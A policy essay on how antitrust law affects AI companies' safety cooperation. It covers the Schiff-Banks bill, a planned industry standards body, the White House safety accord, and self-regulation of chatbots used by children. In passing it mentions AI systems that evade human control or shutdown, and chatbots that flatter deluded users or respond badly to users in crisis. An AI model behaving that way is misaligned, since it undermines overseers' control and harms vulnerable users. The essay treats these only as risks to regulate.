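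Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but companies' requests for both legislation and an antitrust exemption don't confirm it. A company that wanted to hold back its rivals would make both requests, but so would one that sincerely wanted stricter safety rules, because legislation takes years and an agreement between companies could cover the gap. Officials can tell the two apart only by looking at what the companies propose to do with an exemption.

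### The proposed Act and its six risks

Congress already had a narrower exemption in front of it. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- AI that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, weaponises or deploys in a way that significantly threatens national security.
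- Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it, that is likely to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
- A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system for which they have authority or responsibility.
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
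- Weak protection against unauthorised access, where the access creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information and help one another in good faith to deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release of a model if they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The Department would not have to approve the plan and would have to keep the notice from the public. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase these risks overall.

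Senator Banks's office says in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, boycotts and similar conduct. But the bill's list of forbidden conduct applies to the clause on sharing information and not to the clause on delaying releases, where a court would have to rely on the "exclusive purpose" test. Abuse seems more likely in a joint delay, so the list ought to cover both clauses.

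None of the six risks explicitly includes suicide, self-harm, children, emotional dependence, delusions or sexual images. The bill mentions "public health or safety" only as something that an infrastructure failure might affect. The weapons clause would cover a chatbot that gave substantial help with a nerve agent, but not one that helped a teenager choose a rifle or find a map of a school.

The clause on loss of control includes a "user" among those whose ability to shut down the AI matters. A lawyer could argue that someone too attached to a companion app to close it has lost that ability. A court would probably disagree, since the clause is mainly about systems that evade human control and the company would have the burden of proof.

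"Unauthorized access" in the bill does not cover people who trick an image generator into making a sexual image of a stranger. The term includes unauthorised use, which might describe what they do, but the access must also create one of the other listed risks or serve a hostile country, and such an image does neither.

The bill would therefore protect none of the three imagined agreements. It could even make companies more wary of sharing information about consumer harms. Suppose they set up one exchange for reports about both cyberattacks and suicidal users. If the reports about suicidal users were more than an "insubstantial part" of it, they might lose their protection for the whole exchange. To avoid that risk, they would have to run separate systems, and their lawyers would be much more comfortable with the one for cyberattacks.

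As of late August, FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) listed no action on the House version of the bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

Congress could add consumer harms in a few lines. A sensible addition would protect the exchange of test methods and failure reports about users who are minors or in crisis, but not joint decisions to withdraw a product. Legislators can decide for themselves whether children should have romantic chatbots, a question already before them in the GUARD Act.

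### Does uncertainty prevent useful cooperation?

Supporters of an exemption argue that companies' internal legal reviews, as well as the law itself, can discourage researchers from sharing safety information. A researcher who finds a dangerous fault in one company's model may suspect that a rival's has it too. To call someone at the rival, the researcher first needs permission from a company lawyer, who has to analyse the facts and gets no credit if the call goes well, so the researcher may give up. Just Security quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would block most such contact. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may find it even harder to get approval.

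They can also point to cybersecurity. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies announced that antitrust was no obstacle to legitimate sharing, but their announcement did not bind private plaintiffs. Congress therefore passed an exemption in 2015, which is the model for the current bill. Just Security accepts that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but argues that it made the law far clearer.

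The article was written by people who helped develop the proposal behind the current bill, and its endorsers include Google, according to Senator Schiff's office in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong. But the case for a law that mostly reassures people depends on how many useful conversations fear of antitrust liability prevents, and nobody outside the companies can count those.

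Critics reply that companies already have enough freedom. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Cohere, a smaller developer, has used the word "cartel" about the leading companies' cooperation.

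An antitrust exemption could entrench the leading companies even if they didn't conspire to exclude competitors. Suppose the four largest chatbot companies agreed on an age-check system that cost $5 million a year to run, and app stores then required it. A company with 50 million users would pay 10 cents per user each year, while a start-up with 100,000 users would pay $50. That cost could keep the start-up out of the market, even though its chatbot might have been safer for children. A joint pause would also favor whichever companies were ahead when it began.

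For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption, though at least one was open to it, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition after *Professional Engineers*, but still preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can revise a law.

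The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so the survey is not a representative poll of the profession. But most of these experts saw no need for an exemption even for a slowdown, which is about the hardest kind of safety agreement to defend. They would presumably see even less need for one covering an agreement to publish crisis-test scores.

### Protection that companies can already use

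A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither binds private plaintiffs, though a favourable letter would probably make a suit less attractive.

These reviews often take months. Just Security considers that too slow for security threats, which is fair when someone is already attacking a model. But the delay is a poor reason not to use the reviews for a crisis test, because clinicians need months to write the scenarios anyway, and the companies could wait for the letter during that time.

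The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is one of two statutes that also reduce the risk. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the agencies, it also limits damages to the actual loss, which in the subscription example would be $120 million instead of $360 million. A joint project to build a suicide-risk test could easily have a formal contract, although Just Security objects that fast-moving security work rarely suits one. The Act does not cover agreements to restrict output, so it would not help with a joint withdrawal of companion apps. Felstead suggests extending it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a time-limited and reviewable process.

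A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies whose employees sit on their committees. A developer that helped write a standard for companion apps would therefore still need to avoid anticompetitive conduct in the meetings.

European law leaves somewhat more room for safety agreements. The EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A regulation on joint research automatically exempts agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. OpenAI and Google together would probably exceed that share for chatbots, so they would have to assess for themselves whether their agreement met the treaty's conditions. The regulation does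 not allow partners to limit output or sales.

In 1999, however, the European Commission granted an antitrust exemption to an agreement in which the makers of nearly all of Europe's washing machines stopped producing their least efficient models. The Commission counted the environmental benefit as well as the savings for buyers. An agreement to stop offering romantic chatbots to minors might therefore have a better chance of being allowed in the EU than in the United States, although companies that operate worldwide would have to comply with the law in both.

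### How much antitrust explains

Antitrust probably explains only a small part of the lack of shared norms for consumer products, because many of the missing safeguards need no agreement between competitors. A company can tell its model that the user is 13, publish its own failure rates or let an outside assessor test its live app. When xAI restricted Grok on X, it did not fix the standalone Grok app, although antitrust law did not prevent it from doing so.

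Developers have also cooperated without an antitrust exemption when they wanted to. Eleven companies signed the child-safety commitments in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Legal caution may have limited what they attempted, and could be one reason the child-safety signatories set no common failure rate. But the examples that the Forum and the bill's supporters give of cooperation blocked by antitrust law involve distillation, dangerous capabilities and access to unreleased models, not crisis replies or companion apps.

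Antitrust law better explains why companies have not made agreements that would drive away users, such as a joint limit on flattery or romantic chat. Companies also have the strongest commercial reasons to avoid these agreements, so it is hard to tell how much the law deters them. A clear exemption would help to distinguish the legal deterrent from the commercial one. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that companies able to coordinate on threats without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

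Developers could answer much of the antitrust question without waiting for Congress. Each could publish its scores on an open test of how AI products respond to users in crisis, and they could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a shared database of failures. If the Department refused or took two years to reply, the complaint that antitrust law impedes cooperation on safety would be much more convincing.

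## The proposed standards body and the White House accord

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an industry standards body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Both schemes are voluntary and mainly concern the dangers of the most powerful models, such as help with cyberattacks. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, has a project on chatbots used by children, but that project is at a much earlier stage.

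### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it also licenses the people who work for them, watches the markets for manipulation, and is funded by members' fees. The law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to leave the business. This gives firms a strong reason to pay its fines. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers false information about their accounts.

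The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that the SEC can add to or delete FINRA's rules, and that a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who may have no material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry. The public majority and the SEC are meant to stop brokers from writing rules that mainly suit themselves.

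### From a federal plan to a private one

Google proposed a similar body for AI in June 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls it a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that would check developers' safety practices before they launch their most powerful models in the United States. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal version of the idea. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the body would vet models before release and slow the industry if necessary. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that independent technical experts would review the models, and that government agencies and national laboratories would help design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hassabis wanted the industry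 to provide most of the money because the tests need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

The Trump administration considered its own version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, but the plan stalled. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised the president against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). According to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*) reports that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

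The companies decided to go ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and specify how developers should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the government's testing centre. It had a list of possible leaders but had not yet contacted all of them. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch since.

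| Feature | FINRA | The federal version that Google and Hassabis proposed | The private body planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Google would include every developer of a frontier model | Undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly from the industry | Not announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Little detail | Not announced |
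| Government supervisor | The SEC | Yes, but Google left the choice of agency open | None |

Without a supervisor or compulsory membership, the private body would resemble a trade association more than FINRA. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave, which would matter a great deal if the body were expected to stop product launches, but little if it only published test methods and certified auditors. Thomas, who supports a FINRA for AI, notes that even the federal proposals did not describe who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. He thinks binding rules would require an act of Congress, which should also exempt the members' safety work from antitrust law.

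### Cohere's objection

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but argued that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe, as reported in the Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

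Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection doesn't depend on anyone conspiring. If the authority certified only the most powerful models, and Cohere's fell below the threshold, Cohere would pay nothing and have no vote. If large customers then began to insist on a certificate, Cohere would have to meet rules it had no part in writing or lose those sales.

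The choice of threshold is therefore commercial as well as technical. Thomas would give the decision to a government agency, warning that established companies would want to set the threshold to their own advantage. Under the private plan, the authority would decide which models need assessment. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

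The founders could answer much of this by copying FINRA's public majority and giving smaller developers a vote. That would also help the authority if it faced an antitrust challenge. A voluntary body controlled by its largest members would have much more trouble persuading outsiders that its rules were about safety.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan with these main elements:

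- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- Staff with authority: the people responsible for oversight have enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems.
- Outside evaluation: third parties assess the company against broad requirements.
- Board oversight: an independent committee of the board reviews progress reports on the controls.

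The accord has no legal force. House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary, and the White House announced no way to enforce them. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Rival companies have some reason to police each other, since each would like the others to face scrutiny, but they need access to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other special access for their joint tests in 2025, and the announced terms of the accord include no similar arrangement. Outside auditors could check the companies instead if they used the same tests for every company and published the results.

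The accord's one advantage over the planned authority is that Meta and xAI signed it. Meta's signature probably also indicates how little the accord requires, given Zuckerberg's reported opposition to the standards body. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start". It may have some indirect legal effect, because a company that signs the accord and ignores it could face a deception claim like those eight states brought against OpenAI in October.

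### Neither scheme is about everyday harms

유 (2026) reports in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* that the accord's text concerns companies that develop and deploy frontier models. The published accounts of its four points mention hacking but not children, suicide, delusions or sexual images. A company could decide that a chatbot that flatters a deluded user is not behaving as intended and monitor for this under the accord, but nothing obliges it to. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. Duball notes that he left out the FTC, the consumer protection agency.

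Google deliberately leaves consumer harms out of its proposed standards body, stating in its paper that chatbots raise "social and consumer safety issues distinct from the national security issues" of frontier models. A company would have to join if it had developed a frontier model. Google would at first define such a model by the amount of computation used to train it (10²⁶ arithmetic operations), and later by whether it could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Neither test measures harm to consumers, so a companion app could drive thousands of teenagers to despair without meeting either one.

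There are good reasons to keep the two subjects apart. People who can judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent are rarely experts on teenage depression. The evidence also needs different treatment. Google wants audit reports to stay confidential, which makes sense for security flaws, but parents can't use a confidential report on how a chatbot replies to a suicidal child.

But a separate approach to consumer harms is of little use unless someone develops it. The large developers already have the Frontier Model Forum, which concentrates on "significant risks to public safety and national security", and the new authority would give them a second organisation for much the same risks. They have no equivalent for replies to users in crisis. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) criticises Google for making this kind of distinction.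 FINRA is also an odd model for a body that ignores ordinary customers, since protecting them is a large part of FINRA's work, as the Robinhood fine shows.

For chatbots, Google would rather adapt existing law. It wants a federal law that bans gamified rewards and requires guidelines on how AI interacts with minors, notices that chatbots are not sentient, and "pause-and-direct" protocols when someone asks about self-harm. A law would at least bind small companies as well as large ones. But the pause-and-direct requirement needs care, because it sounds like Gemini's disputed practice of redirecting high-risk messages instead of continuing the conversation, and Congress could make that practice compulsory for every company.

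Some of the authority's planned work would be useful for consumer products with little extra effort. If it writes a standard incident report form, it could add categories for self-harm, violence and sexual images. Auditors it certifies could also run a common crisis test.

### The initiative on chatbots used by children

BBB National Programs started its project on companion chatbots in late 2025 through a foundation, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation. Mary Engle, who leads its policy work, argued that parental controls and Character.AI's ban on long conversations with minors were not enough, because children can evade controls, open new accounts or switch apps (Engle, in *AI Chatbot Companions*). She thinks the solution is for companies to agree on standards and let someone else check them.

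The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* covers much of what the planned authority would leave out. It lists encouragement of harm to oneself or others, unhealthy attachment, sexually explicit roleplay, compulsive use, deceptive practices and misuse of personal data. However, it is about children and teenagers, so it would not help an adult in a delusional spiral.

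Slides from May 2026 divide the work into two phases (Engle, Atleson and Evans (2026), in *AI Companion Tech Governance*). In the first, chatbot companies would work with experts on child development and AI safety to draft safeguards. The draft would include a list of harms and chatbot behaviours, general principles, tests of how often harm occurs, and standards for how a chatbot should behave. In the second, the center would publish the safeguards, persuade companies to adopt them and create an outside body to hold companies to them.

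The slides mark both phases as "proposed". They list types of participants, including chatbot developers, makers of consumer goods, gaming and advertising firms, psychologists and children's groups, but do not name any AI company. The project's web page still invites companies to fill in a form and arrange a phone call. The safeguards are therefore still only planned, and it is too early to judge whether OpenAI or Replika would accept them.

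The plan for tests is the most promising part. Several groups have already built such tests, including *SAFE-Teen* and the Youth AI Safety Institute's crisis prompts, so the center could adopt one instead of building its own. That would leave more time for the harder job of getting companies to take it.

### Self-regulation of video games and food advertising

BBB National Programs has run the Children's Advertising Review Unit since 1974. The unit checks advertisements aimed at children under 13 and asks companies to change those that break its guidelines. Engle cites this record in support of the chatbot project but gives no figures on how often companies comply, and the evidence for two other schemes is better.

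In 1993 US senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to impose a rating system if the industry did not create one. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board the next year. The board gives each game an age rating and can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content from it. Console makers don't allow unrated games on their machines and most large shops wouldn't stock them, so almost every major publisher had to take part.

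The FTC measured how well shops applied the ratings by sending in unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16. In 2000 they bought games rated for ages 17 and over in 85% of attempts. By 2012 that had fallen to 13%. For music with a warning label for explicit content, the rate fell only from 85% to 47%. The music label did not set a minimum age, and the record industry had no comparable system of enforcement. This suggests that labels reduce sales to children much less without a minimum age and enforcement, although shops and parents may also have worried more about games. The surveys did not measure what children played at home.

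The threat of law seems to have mattered most at the start. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, but the FTC's figure was 13% both shortly before the ruling and a year later. By then, stores were probably refusing to sell these games to children out of habit.

Self-regulation worked less well for food advertising. In 2006 the Better Business Bureaus, from which BBB National Programs later separated, launched a scheme in which large food companies promised to advertise healthier products to children. At first each company wrote its own definition of "healthier". Dale Kunkel and colleagues found that about 84% of food advertisements on children's television in 2005 were for products in the least healthy category, and that the share was still about 73% in 2009. More than a quarter of the advertisements came from companies outside the scheme.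 The members agreed on common nutritional standards in 2011, within months of federal agencies proposing to write their own.

### How the AI schemes compare

These precedents suggest that self-regulation works best when outsiders can see a breach, members face penalties for breaking the rules, legislators are ready to step in, and few companies stay out. The table shows how each scheme compares on these four conditions.

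| Scheme | Visible breaches | Penalties | Threat of law | Companies outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-game ratings | Yes, through test purchases | Fines and loss of sales | Strong at the start | Very few |
| Food advertising pledge | Yes, the advertisements were public | Weak | Weak until 2011 | Source of over a quarter of advertisements in 2009 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unclear | Not announced | Weak at federal level | Probably Meta and many open-model developers at first |
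| White House accord | Unclear | None | Weak at federal level | Every developer except the six signatories |
| BBB chatbot initiative | Possible, if it tests live apps | Undecided | Strong in many states | Unknown |

Harmful chatbot replies are harder to monitor than advertisements or the ratings on boxes, which anyone can see. A harmful reply appears on one person's phone, and the same prompt may produce a good reply the next day. The FTC dealt with a similar problem by sending teenage shoppers into stores to see how cashiers treated children. Testers do the same with chatbots when they open ordinary accounts as 13-year-olds. A yearly survey that gave every major chatbot the same prompts would show whether a pledge had changed anything. A regulator in any state with a chatbot law could commission one.

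Enforcing penalties requires someone who can keep a product from reaching customers. Retailers and console makers did this for games, and the Apple and Google app stores could do it for chatbots. Because Google would then be deciding whether to exclude competitors of its own chatbot, Gemini, the decision should follow automatically from an independent body's findings.

Legal pressure is strongest on the harms that the big companies have done least to regulate together. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse. But developers of consumer chatbots face state laws that already apply, lawsuits from families and attorneys general, and several bills on children. This pressure should help BBB National Programs recruit members. It may also discourage companies from joining if they conclude that they will have to follow state law anyway and gain nothing from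 a second set of rules.

### Companies outside the scheme

A scheme that covered only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still reach most American chatbot users, but it would miss a small number at much higher risk. Suppose that 1,000 people in crisis turn to a chatbot, 950 of them to products inside the scheme and 50 to companion apps outside it. Suppose also that the products inside respond badly to 20% of users and the apps outside to 80%, which is roughly the kind of gap that the Singaporean test MIRROR-Eval found. Then 190 people would get a bad response inside the scheme and 40 outside it.

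If the scheme halves the members' rate of bad outcomes, the total falls from 230 to 135, so the scheme is well worth having even though it does nothing about the worst products. But if the new rules make the members' chatbots less fun, and 100 of their 950 users switch to companion apps, the members account for 85 bad outcomes and the outsiders for 120. The total is then 205, and most of the benefit is lost. Rules against romance and flattery are the most likely to drive people away, so they most need to cover outsiders as well as members.

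Shared norms could in principle cover companion apps. Many run on a larger company's model, and that company could require them to pass a common test before granting access. Most also depend on app stores. But small companies come and go quickly, so a scheme that takes a year to admit and assess members would always lag behind the market.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because even if a model was trained carefully and passed every test, anyone who downloads it can train it further to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Thomas proposes to put the burden on whoever offers such a model to the public. The supervising agency would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed its tests. Companies could offer only registered models and would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas designed this to address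 weapons and cyberattacks, but it would work equally well for a companion app that rents American servers.

Industry standards would not stop people from running a model on their own computers. With a chatbot, the person most at risk is usually the one who installed it, and few people in crisis will go to that trouble. Image generators are a more serious gap, because one person at home can produce sexual images of many others. No industry scheme can prevent that, so the remaining remedy is criminal law.

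American children's privacy law is one model for combining self-regulation with rules for everyone. The law applies to every website aimed at children under 13, but the FTC treats a company as complying if it joins an FTC-approved programme and follows that programme's rules. The Children's Advertising Review Unit has run one such programme since 2001. Companies that don't join must still obey the law, so they gain nothing by staying out.

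The FTC's supervision has sometimes had consequences. In 2021, for example, one organisation stopped running its programme after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly. The FTC has explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory bodies in children's privacy and horse racing, and an energy regulator supervises the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) is therefore mistaken in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with such authority.

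A chatbot law could work the same way. Congress or a state would set a maximum failure rate for every consumer chatbot on a common crisis test, and companies could prove they met it through an approved assessor, such as the body BBB National Programs wants to create. The hard part would be writing a test good enough to put into law.
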